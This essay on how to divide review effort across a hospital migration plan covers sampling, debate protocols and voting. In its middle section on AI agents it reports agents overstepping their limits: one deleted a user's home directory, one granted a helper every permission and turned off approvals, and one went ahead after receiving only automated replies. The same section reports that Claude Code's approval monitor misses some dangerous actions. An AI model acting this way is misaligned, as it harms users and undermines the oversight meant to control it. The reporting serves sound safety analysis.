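We can measure harm instead of success. If a missed flaw in step i does harm cᵢ, and harms add up, the plan's expected harm is the sum of cᵢ × qᵢ × mᵢ over all steps. A rise in one step's residual flaw rate, qᵢ × mᵢ, raises expected harm by cᵢ times that rise. So cᵢ, the step's criticality, takes the place of Birnbaum importance.

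### Review time as search effort

The hospital can't decide how long to spend on each step from criticality alone. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked on the US Navy's search for submarines in the Second World War, studied how to divide a fixed amount of searching among several areas. We can divide review time among steps the same way.

Suppose t minutes of review miss a flaw with probability e^(−at), where a is higher for flaws that are easier to find. If two minutes give a 10% miss rate, a is about 1.15, and every further two minutes divide the miss rate by ten. The expected harm left in step i is cᵢqᵢe^(−aᵢtᵢ), where qᵢ is the probability that the step has a flaw and cᵢ is the harm that flaw would cause if missed. The value of spending more time on the step is the rate at which this expected harm falls as tᵢ increases.

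value of the next minute = aᵢ × cᵢ × qᵢ × e^(−aᵢtᵢ)

If the next minute is worth more on step A than on step B, moving a little time from B to A reduces the total harm. The best split is therefore the one where no such move helps. The last minute has the same value, λ, on every step that gets any time, and steps whose first minute is worth less than λ get none. Solving for the time gives:

tᵢ = (1 / aᵢ) × ln(aᵢcᵢqᵢ / λ)

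We then choose λ so that the times add up to the total available.

Suppose the hospital has 400 minutes for its 200 steps and rates the harm from a missed flaw at 100 for 20 critical steps, 10 for 80 ordinary ones and 1 for 100 minor ones. The flaw rate and a are the same for all of them. Each tenfold rise in harm then earns a step two more minutes. If a minor step gets t minutes:

100t + 80(t + 2) + 20(t + 4) = 400

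This gives t = 0.8.

| Kind of step | Steps | Harm from a missed flaw | Minutes per step | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 | 100 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| Ordinary | 80 | 10 | 2.8 | 4% |
| Minor | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 40% |

Expected harm falls to 0.8 units, from 2.9 when every step gets two minutes, because the flaws that remain are less serious. But plan-level assurance also falls, from 82% to 65%, because the reviewer now misses 40% of the flaws in half of the plan. If the hospital had only 200 minutes, the minor steps would get none, the ordinary ones 1.6 minutes each and the critical ones 3.6.

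Unlike FMEA scores, the harm ratings here have to be proportional to the harm, so a step rated twice as high should be twice as harmful. The ratings can still be rough, because doubling one step's rating adds only about 0.6 of a minute to its review.

The best way to divide review time also depends on how easily a reviewer can find a flaw in each step. Suppose two steps are equally critical, but a reviewer needs two minutes to reach a 10% miss rate on the first and 20 minutes on the second. The first two minutes should all go to the easier step, because they remove far more risk there. After that, the harder step should get ten of every eleven minutes.

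FMEA gives hard-to-detect flaws a higher priority from the start. Its risk priority number reflects how much risk there is, while Koopman's rule depends on how much of that risk another minute of review would remove. If reading barely helps, the hospital should look for another kind of check, such as a trial run on copied records.

The exponential formula also assumes that more time always helps. If half of the reviewer's misses come from a false belief about the new system, doubling her time on a step lowers the miss rate from 10% to about 5%, rather than to the 1% given by the formula.

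### When a critical step gets the wrong label

Suppose the hospital uses just two labels, critical for 20 steps and routine for 180. If every step gets two minutes, the chance that no critical step has an undetected flaw is 0.999^20, or 98.0%. Doubling the time on the critical steps cuts their miss rate from 10% to 1% and raises this chance:

0.9999^20 ≈ 99.8%

A critical flaw now gets through in about one plan in 500 instead of one in 50. The hospital might be tempted to save time by leaving the routine steps unreviewed. But if two of the critical steps are among them by mistake, each has a 1% chance of a flaw that nobody will look for:

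0.9999^18 × 0.99^2 ≈ 97.8%

This is slightly worse than treating all the steps alike. More generally, if the labeller recognises a share ρ of the critical steps, their overall miss rate is (1 − ρ) + ρ × 1%, which is below the original 10% only if ρ is above about 91%.

Most of the damage comes from skipping the routine steps altogether. If the hospital instead takes the extra 40 minutes evenly from the 180 routine steps, each still gets about 1 minute 47 seconds, and their miss rate rises from 10% to 13%. If the same two labels are wrong, the assurance against a critical flaw is 99.6%. I would use labels to move time between steps, and skip a step only when someone has checked its label.

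The calculation also assumes that mislabelled steps are no more likely to be flawed than others, which is optimistic. A planner who doesn't realise that the old weights are in pounds will probably describe step 118 as routine copying. If the two mislabelled steps each had a 5% chance of a flaw, assurance against a critical flaw would fall to 90%.

### How well AI agents recognise consequential actions

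AI agents that use a computer for someone face a similar labelling problem, because they must decide which actions need the user's approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this overall rate an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were not real failures. The rate was at least 99.9% for three critical kinds of action (financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions).

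A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported rates for Sol, the largest model in the family, of 93% overall, 98% for financial transactions and 99% for high-stakes messages. The older GPT-5.5 scored 94%, 100% and 98%, so the results show no clear progress. They don't count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every action would score 100%.

Claude Code's automated check has a related task, but it looks for dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised. According to Anthropic, it missed 17% of the real dangerous actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In a later test with deliberate attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of those attacks, but the check also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

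The table shows what would happen if the hospital's labeller missed critical steps at these rates, the reviewer spent four minutes on each step labelled critical, and nobody reviewed the rest. Uniform review gives 98.0%.

| Test | Actions missed | Assurance against a critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high-stakes messages | 1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, financial transactions | 2% | 99.4% |
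| Claude Code's check, artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all confirmations | 7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Code's check, real dangerous actions | 17% | 96.5% |

Choosing which steps get the most review works best for actions that are easy to name in advance, such as payments. It works less well for steps like step 118, whose wording doesn't show that it is dangerous.

Another difficulty may be judging what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined to explain the 17%, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

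OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports outcomes rather than confirmation rates for workplace tests with deliberately ambiguous instructions. A written policy on when to ask the user cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Scoring 98% for confirming transactions in one test evidently didn't guarantee that the model would behave well in a harder one. The policy made little difference for the newer Astra, whose rate of unintended outcomes was 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it.

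Asking for permission is also useless if the agent doesn't wait for a proper answer. The same card describes simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra often asked but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

### Actions that never reach the check

An approval check can catch only problems in the actions it receives. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns that the separate review agent evaluates only Codex's requests to cross a boundary. Claude Code's automatic mode runs read-only and search tools without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project without one, because users can inspect those edits through version control. Both rules are reasonable, but each treats a whole class of actions as routine.

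besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which such rules seem to have done badly. Claude Code took 253 actions in scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. An AI judge, with some human verification, counted 142 of the actions as ones the system should have blocked. Of those, 115 went through, an overall miss rate of 81%. The check itself saw only 160 actions and missed 70% of the dangerous ones among them.

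We can calculate from these figures that 93 actions skipped the check and 51 of them were dangerous, so more than half of the actions treated as routine were mislabelled. I wouldn't use the 81% as a general miss rate, because this is a second-hand account of a test designed to be difficult, and the result depends heavily on what the judge counted as dangerous. It still shows why the hospital should measure its labelling and its review separately, since a better reviewer would not have caught the 51 dangerous actions that skipped the check.

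### Who should label the steps

Labels from the planner, who knows the steps best, are still least reliable where the plan is flawed, because the same misunderstanding can produce both the flaw and the wrong label. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6, running without a sandbox, deleted users' files in a handful of cases. It tried to change a setting for a temporary directory and wiped the user's whole home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. If the agent had labelled its own commands beforehand, it might well have marked that one as routine.

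Planners may also have a reason to label steps routine, since routine steps get less review and cause fewer delays. An AI planner can do something similar without intending to deceive. In OpenAI's simulation of Astra's use inside the company, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission across three connected systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and put it on a schedule.

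Users aren't necessarily better at deciding which steps need review. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Automatic mode ignores the broadest rules.

The hospital should therefore give the labelling to someone other than the planner, ideally someone who knows how the wards work. A pharmacist would see at once that a child's weight determines doses. She should label the steps before seeing the planner's labels or reasons. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its automated check so that they can't sway it toward approval. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the check did worse on the real dangerous actions.

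She also needs written criteria for which steps are critical. The hospital could include any step that deletes data, can't be undone, changes which patient a record belongs to, or affects a dose, an allergy or a test order. When she is unsure, she should label the step critical, because mislabeling ten routine steps adds 20 minutes of review, while mislabeling one critical step can raise its miss rate from 1% to 100%.

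If the planner and the pharmacist label the plan separately, a step should count as critical when either of them says so. Like two reviewers, they may still both overlook the same step, particularly if its danger depends on another step. For example, closing the open laboratory orders on Saturday is dangerous because a later step has to copy them, but it looks routine on its own. The labellers should therefore read the whole plan first and check the labels again whenever the planner changes it. The hospital can estimate how many critical steps they still missed by having someone review a random sample of the steps labelled routine.

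## Checking a sample instead of every step

The hospital could use random sampling for the plan as well as for its labels. The reviewer would check 60 of the 200 steps, and if she found nothing wrong, the hospital would accept the other 140 unread. Factories have judged goods this way for about a century. Sampling works well when a few bad items do little harm, but it is a poor way to approve a plan that one flaw can ruin.

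### How acceptance sampling works

In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector draws a random sample from a batch of goods, called a lot, and counts the defective items. If the count is within a set limit, the buyer accepts the whole lot. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, aimed to protect buyers in this way at the lowest inspection cost. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how the US military used the method on bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

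Suppose the hospital buys 200 barcode scanners for its wards. It tests 20 at random and accepts the delivery if no more than one fails.

| Faulty scanners in the delivery | Chance that the hospital accepts it |
|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 99% |
| 10 (5%) | 74% |
| 20 (10%) | 38% |
| 40 (20%) | 6% |

A graph of these chances is the sampling plan's *operating characteristic curve*. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a lot of acceptable quality, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting an intolerably bad one. If the hospital and its supplier agree that 1% faulty is acceptable and 20% is intolerable, the producer's risk is 1% and the consumer's risk is 6%. Typical values for both run from 1% to 20%, according to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*

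The sampling plan that requires the least inspection often allows a few defects. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, assume that when a sample fails, someone inspects the rest of the lot and replaces every defective item, so rejecting a good lot creates much unnecessary work. In their example, lots of 1,000 items are normally 0.45% defective, and a lot that is 3% defective must have only a 10% chance of acceptance. Sampling 75 items and allowing no defects meets this requirement, but it rejects 29% of normal lots, and inspectors check an average of 340 items per lot. Sampling 170 items and allowing two defects gives the same protection, and inspectors check an average of only 205 items per lot.

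*The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces how wartime sampling plans grew into a US military standard. The international counterpart is the ISO 2859 series. Its first part, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. Much of the buyer's protection comes from rules that tighten inspection when quality falls and relax it when quality stays good, and a one-off plan can't benefit from them. The part for isolated lots, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), is a closer match, but its criterion is still the percentage of bad items in a lot.

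Dodge and Romig stated that a buyer who samples gives up the assurance that every piece is good. They also warned that sampling may be unsuitable for a characteristic vital to the product if inspectors can feasibly check every item.

### What a clean sample says about a plan

If D of a plan's n steps are flawed, the chance that a random sample of s steps contains none of them is:

P(no flawed step in the sample) = C(n − D, s) / C(n, s)

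Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the formula comes from the *hypergeometric distribution*. For a single flawed step, it simplifies to 1 − s/n, so a sample of 60 of the hospital's 200 steps leaves out that step 70% of the time.

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. The hospital's reviewer misses 10% of flaws, so she catches a single flaw only if it is in her sample (30%) and she recognises it (90%). Her chance of catching it is 27%, and she overlooks it 73% of the time. For several flaws, a good approximation is:

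P(reviewer finds nothing) ≈ [1 − (s/n)(1 − m)]^D

| Flawed steps in the plan | Perfect reviewer finds nothing | Reviewer with m = 10% finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 73% |
| 2 | 49% | 53% |
| 5 | 16% | 20% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% |

The sample would almost certainly expose a plan with ten flaws, but it would probably pass a plan with one.

We can also use a clean sample to estimate the highest plausible flaw rate. If a share p of steps is flawed, the probability that s random checks find no flaws is about (1 − p)^s. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/s, so after s clean checks we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/s of the steps are flawed (the *rule of three*). If the reviewer misses a share m of flaws, the limit rises to 3/[s(1 − m)].

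With 60 clean checks, the limit is 5% for a perfect reviewer and 5.6% for the hospital's. In a 200-step plan, that would be 10 or 11 flawed steps. (The exact hypergeometric limits are slightly lower, at 8 and 9, because the sample covers a large part of the plan.)

The rule of three doesn't depend on the plan's length. Sixty checks that find no flaws give an upper limit of about 5% on the flaw rate even in a plan of 20,000 steps, but 5% of 20,000 is 1,000 flawed steps. That limit isn't enough for a plan that one flaw can ruin, because it applies to the share of flawed steps rather than their number. To have a 95% chance of finding a single flawed step among 200, a perfect reviewer would have to check 190 steps. A reviewer who misses 10% of flaws couldn't reach 95% even by checking all 200.

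At a flaw rate of 1%, plan-level assurance after the reviewer has checked 60 steps and the planner has repaired what she found is:

0.999^60 × 0.99^140 ≈ 23%

The 23% compares with 13% with no review and 82% when every step is reviewed. If we already know the flaw rate and the flaws are independent, finding no flaws in the sample doesn't raise the 23%, because we learn nothing about the other 140 steps from the 60 we checked.

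The hospital could follow Dodge and Romig and review the remaining steps whenever it finds a flaw in the sample, which would happen for 42% of plans. Assurance would rise to 48%, and the hospital would review an average of 119 steps per plan. But it would do equally well if it ignored the sample's result and picked 42% of plans at random for full review.

A sample is more useful when planners have different flaw rates. Suppose again that half of the plans come from the careful planner, with a flaw rate of 0.1%, and half from the hurried one, with a rate of 1.9%. By checking a sample, the reviewer would find a flaw in 5% of the careful planner's plans and 64% of the hurried planner's. A clean sample would raise the chance that the plan came from the careful planner from 50% to 73%. The hospital could then concentrate its full reviews on the plans that are probably worse.

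Reviewer error also removes a guarantee that factories rely on. If the reviewer caught every flaw and fully reviewed any plan that failed its sample, the hospital's plans would keep at most 0.85 flaws on average, however careless the planner was, because very bad plans would nearly always fail and be completely repaired. Dodge and Romig call this ceiling, expressed as a percentage, the average outgoing quality limit. There is no such ceiling when the reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If a fifth of the steps were flawed, nearly every plan would get a full review, but about four flaws would still remain in each.

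### Comparing the schemes at equal effort

A fair comparison gives the reviewer the same total time whether she checks 60 steps or 200. Suppose she has 400 minutes and, as in the search formula, every two minutes she spends on a step divides her miss rate by ten.

| Steps reviewed | Minutes per step | Miss rate on those steps | Share of all flaws caught | Plan-level assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
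| 200 | 2 | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 4 | 1% | 50% | 36% |
| 60 | 6.7 | 0.05% | 30% | 24% |

Even a nearly perfect check of 60 steps can't make up for the 140 that nobody reads.

The better scheme is the one that catches the larger share of all flaws, which is the share of steps reviewed times the catch rate on those steps. Reviewing a sample carefully can therefore be better than looking quickly at every step, if the quick look catches very little. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused only about 14% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who checked 30% of the steps and caught 90% of the flaws in them would catch 27% of all flaws. For the hospital's plan, this would raise the assurance from 18% to 23%, which is still too low to justify going ahead.

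### Where sampling is the better choice

Sampling works well when there are many similar items and an error in one doesn't ruin the rest. The hospital will load millions of past visits, and a wrong clinic name on one of them may only be a nuisance. If a clerk compares 300 randomly chosen visits with the old system and finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the visits are wrong. The clerk can also read the original notes for all 300, which would be impossible for millions of visits.

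This kind of sampling could catch the flaw in step 118, the missing conversion from pounds to kilograms. A sample of 60 steps would probably leave step 118 out. But on a trial run with copied records, the step would enter the wrong weight for every child under two with a weight on file, so a clerk who checked five of these children's records would find five wrong weights. The flaw is easy to find in the records because one mistake in the plan produces thousands in the data. If a flaw affected only one record in a thousand, a sample of 300 records would miss it 74% of the time.

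The hospital can also use sampling to audit its reviewers. If a senior pharmacist rechecks 300 approved steps from past plans and finds no flaws, the rule of three puts the residual flaw rate at about 1% at most. But the planner's flaw rate was already 1% before review, so this result barely rules out a reviewer who catches nothing. To support 90% assurance for 200-step plans, the pharmacist would need to recheck about 5,700 approved steps, or more than 28 whole plans, and find no flaws. Planting known flaws tests a reviewer with far fewer steps.

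An audit is better at revealing that a review has broken down. If 5% of approved steps are flawed, a random sample of 60 will include at least one flawed step 95% of the time. The hospital can also sample the critical steps more heavily, as long as it doesn't treat the result as an estimate for the whole plan.

### Proofs in which one error shows in many places

Computer scientists can make a few random checks work even when a single error is fatal. They rewrite the argument so that any error spreads through it, much as the flaw in step 118 spreads through the children's records.

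A simpler problem shows how this is possible. Suppose two people each have a list of 200 numbers and want to know whether the lists are identical. If the lists differ in one place, comparing 60 random positions misses the difference 70% of the time. Instead, each person can turn their list into a polynomial: the first number, plus the second times x, plus the third times x², and so on. They then pick x at random from 20,000 values and compare their results. Changing one number in a list changes the result for almost every x, because two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most 199 values of x. A single comparison therefore misses the difference less than 1% of the time.

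A *probabilistically checkable proof* applies a similar idea to a whole argument. The writer converts the proof into a longer text with so much built-in repetition that a false proof fails many of the possible spot checks. Some of the checks test whether the text follows the required format, since a dishonest writer might ignore it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the central result, the PCP theorem, which covers any problem whose solutions a computer can check reasonably quickly. It shows that a verifier can learn something useful about a suitably rewritten solution by reading three randomly chosen bits. The verifier repeats the check to become more certain. If each check had a 50% chance of catching a false proof, ten independent checks would miss it only about one time in a thousand.

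The hospital can't rewrite its plan this way, because the theorem applies only when a correct step has an exact mathematical definition. Whether step 118 is correct depends on what the old weight field contains and what a doctor will do with the new one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false when the checking relies on a black box that can only be queried, such as human judgement.

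### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose having two AI models compete. In one version, the first model writes out all of its work, and the second either accepts it or points to one step that it claims is wrong. A human then judges only that step. If human judgement is consistent and correct, the number of judgements needed stays the same however long the work is.

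Debate avoids the problem with sampling because the opponent chooses which step the human checks, so a single flaw among 200 steps is no longer likely to go unread. This saves the human's time, but the opponent still has to review every step, and the result depends on how well it does so. Suppose the hospital repeats the debate after each repair until the opponent has no more objections. If the opponent misses 10% of flaws and the human dismisses 10% of its valid objections, plan-level assurance is 68%, the same as when two reviewers both have to reject a step. If both models share a blind spot, the opponent won't object to the flaws it hides, so the human won't be asked to judge them.

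In theory, a human judge may need to read very little of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read when the work consists of simple logical operations with two inputs each. For 200 operations, the judge reads 8 bits to learn which operation the opponent disputes, and 3 more for its claimed result and two inputs. For a million operations, the total is 23 bits. The proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so the opponent always finds any error.

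The 2023 protocol requires less computing power from the debaters, but they still have to predict human judgement accurately on any step. People must also be able, in principle, to verify the whole argument by reading it. The paper leaves open what happens when the human judge gives wrong answers to some questions.

The method allows judgements to vary from one person to the next, provided small shifts in them don't change the final answer much. If the chance of a "yes" to any question shifts by a small amount, the chance of a "yes" to the whole must shift by at most about K times that amount, for some number K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a plan that needs 200 separate approvals, K is about 200 and K² is 40,000, so the hospital would do better to have people judge every step.

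Another difficulty is that an opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the faulty one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it came up in experiments as well as in theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve it by changing the opponent's task. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither model can locate an error, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding one.

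Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. But an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the main one. Otherwise the protocol may reject a correct argument. An earlier preprint had an error in its definition of stability that undermined the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it.

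The step-by-step argument for the hospital's plan looks clearly unstable, because lowering each step's chance of being sound from 99.9% to 99.5% cuts the whole plan's chance from 82% to 37%. An estimator that was unsure whether each step's chance was 99.9% or 99.5% could reasonably refuse to accept the plan, even if every step was sound.

Protocols without an opponent also depend on conditions of this kind. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider debate's assumptions unrealistic, particularly the assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They design protocols in which a verifier questions a single model and spot-checks its work. They also cite a proof that no such protocol can cover every task that relies on outside judgement. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

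Chen and colleagues' spot checks do work in some cases, such as a *robust* task, whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers, ε, is wrong. The number of answers to check grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, much as in the rule of three, where ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes about 60 clean checks. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. For the hospital, a majority vote would make each approval more reliable, but the plan would be robust only if it still worked with a few flawed steps.

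## Building plans that survive an undetected flaw

A plan can be built so that some undetected flaws do no harm, although until now we have mostly treated any such flaw as a failure of the whole plan. Suppose the reviewer misses that step 118 loads a baby's weight in pounds as kilograms. If the new system rejects the entry, no doctor will prescribe from the wrong weight.

Let t be the share of undetected flaws that the plan's structure absorbs, meaning that something stops them before they do harm.

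harmful residual flaw rate = q × m × (1 − t)

In this section, assurance means the chance that no flaw does harm. If the hospital's plan keeps 80% of undetected flaws from doing harm, the rate of harmful flaws falls from 0.1% to 0.02% per step, and assurance over 200 steps rises from 82% to 96% (0.9998^200). The maximum length for 90% assurance rises from 105 steps to 526. To get the same result from review alone, the reviewer would have to cut her miss rate from 10% to 2%.

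### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The classic proof that structure can make up for faulty parts comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He considered machines made of simple switching parts that each occasionally give a wrong output. In a long chain of such parts, errors build up much as they do in a long plan.

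His basic remedy was to build three copies of the machine, give them the same input and accept the output that at least two of them produce. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. When each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

The part that takes the majority can fail too. If it does so with probability ε, the error becomes:

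ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When ε is 1%, the error rises from 2.8% to 3.7%. Repeating the process can't push the error below ε, and when ε is 8%, the error settles at about 10%. If ε is a sixth or more, repeated voting drives the error towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann's full construction, which works for any network, needs parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time.

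If the parts are good enough, the error stays at a fixed level no matter how long the chain is, because the machine corrects errors before they accumulate. Our formula for a plan includes no such correction, so the plan's assurance keeps falling as it gets longer.

Building a reliable machine from unreliable parts takes a very large number of them. In von Neumann's first construction, the number of parts roughly triples with each extra link in the chain, which he called impractical. He then replaced every wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that fail 0.5% of the time, would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run about eight hours between errors.

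### Parallel routes

Von Neumann's majority is a case of *k-out-of-n redundancy*, in which a job succeeds if at least k of n parallel routes work. (Here n counts routes, not steps.) If each route works with probability p, independently:

P(success) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

The table gives the chance of failure when each route fails 10% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure |
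|---|---|
| One route | 10% |
| Two routes, both must work | 19% |
| Two routes, one must work | 1% |
| Three routes, two must work | 2.8% |
| Five routes, three must work | 0.9% |

One working route out of two is enough only if people can tell which one has failed. Suppose the hospital keeps the old system readable for a month after the move. A nurse who finds no allergy list in the new system can look in the old one, but she has no reason to look if the new system shows her a wrong list. For the same reason, the theory in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) doesn't cover debates between AI models, whose messages are sometimes confidently wrong.

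To correct wrong answers that look right, the hospital needs at least three routes and a vote among them. Two routes are enough to reveal a disagreement, and that may be all the hospital needs to stop a load and call someone.

Parallel routes take money and work, since the hospital has to run both systems and keep staff logins working on each. The routes also fail together when the same flaw affects both, just as reviewers with a shared blind spot miss the same error and vote for the wrong answer.

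### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a task far longer than any plan a hospital would write. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

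The researchers made a separate request to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The model received the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. That position went into the next request, so one uncorrected error could have ruined everything after it.

For each move, the system kept asking until one answer had k more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. Then:

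chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance that every vote is right is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows how much longer plans can be with voting when a model gets 1% of answers wrong.

| Lead required (k) | Average answers per step | Longest task with a 90% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 steps |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1,032 steps |
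| 3 | 3.1 | about 102,000 steps |
| 4 | 4.1 | about 10 million steps |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes it possible to complete a task about 99 times longer. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total computation grows with the number of steps times that logarithm. The steps have to be small, because when one request covers many moves, two answers count as agreeing only if every move matches, and the computation rises exponentially with the number of moves per request.

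Meyerson and colleagues first compared models by projected cost, and estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would cost thousands of dollars less than other proprietary models. They required a lead of three votes before accepting a move, which meant more than three million requests. All of the more than one million moves were correct. The system settled most of them within three rounds of voting, though one took 18.

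The puzzle suits this method unusually well, for reasons that don't apply to the hospital's plan. The prompt included a rule to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, so the model had nothing to plan. A program could compare answers exactly, and the researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run.

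Voting also protected only against mistakes in applying the rule. If the rule had been wrong, the answers would have agreed on wrong moves. Similarly, three AI models told to carry out step 118 as written would all copy 11 pounds as 11 kilograms. For the hospital, this kind of voting would prevent mistakes in carrying out the plan, which our flaw rate doesn't count, but it wouldn't fix flaws in the plan itself.

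### When some steps are much harder than others

If a model usually gets a step wrong, voting makes a wrong result more likely. Suppose the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%. Accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes cuts the chance of a right result from 40% to 23%, and requiring a larger lead cuts it further.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping. The model o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but in puzzles of 168 moves or more, it got a few moves wrong over half the time. Extra votes didn't help because it kept making the same mistake. Handling one move at a time, it failed beyond 143 moves. I find this more informative for the hospital than the million-step result, because a real plan seems more likely to have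 a few very hard steps than a uniform error rate.

LEAD partly solves the problem by letting the model look ahead. If the first answers for a move disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, which gives it a chance to see that a wrong move leads to trouble. The system then uses these longer answers to vote on the move. This extended o4-mini's range to 195 moves, close to the length of the hospital's plan. But if the first answers all give the same wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

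The hard moves differed a lot between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help. By contrast, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting for business tasks, starts by assuming that one model's errors are independent if the requests use different random seeds, though it also considers what happens when they are not. This assumption clearly fails on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping.

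### Safety margins

A safety margin is spare capacity that lets a plan tolerate errors in estimated amounts. If the planner expects the records to take 10 hours to load, the hospital can close the system for 14. Underestimating the loading time by three hours then does no harm, but the margin means the wards work from paper for four more hours.

Several flaws can draw on the same margin. A four-hour margin absorbs one 90-minute delay, but not three. The formula with t treats each flaw as absorbed or not on its own, so it is too optimistic when flaws share a margin. People also tend to treat a margin as free time. If someone schedules staff training in the spare four hours, the margin is gone, even though it still appears in the written plan.

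Margins don't help when the error is too large or isn't a matter of amount. A drug that is safe when the recorded weight is 20% too high may not be when the weight is 120% too high, as in step 118. Margins also don't help when one patient's records are loaded under another's name.

### Automatic checks on a step's output

A check on the output can catch a flaw that reviewers missed in the written plan. For step 118, the hospital could have the new system reject any weight under 2 or over 16 kilograms for a child under two. This would miss the 11-pound baby recorded as 11 kilograms, because that is a normal weight for a toddler. A check that compares weight with age would reject 11 kilograms for a two-month-old.

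The check must also use data that the flaw hasn't affected. Suppose one step closes every open laboratory order on Saturday, and another copies the open orders to another system on Sunday. If a program compares both systems on Sunday, it finds no open orders in either and reports a perfect match. It would find the fault if it used Friday's count of open orders.

If two independent checks stop shares t₁ and t₂ of undetected flaws, together they stop 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂). Checks that stop 80% and 50% would together stop 90%, which would give the hospital 98% assurance.

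Meyerson and colleagues also used a crude output check called red-flagging. Their system discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted and generated a new one. An earlier version had tried to repair the formatting, but bad formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Red-flagging reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is where voting is weakest.

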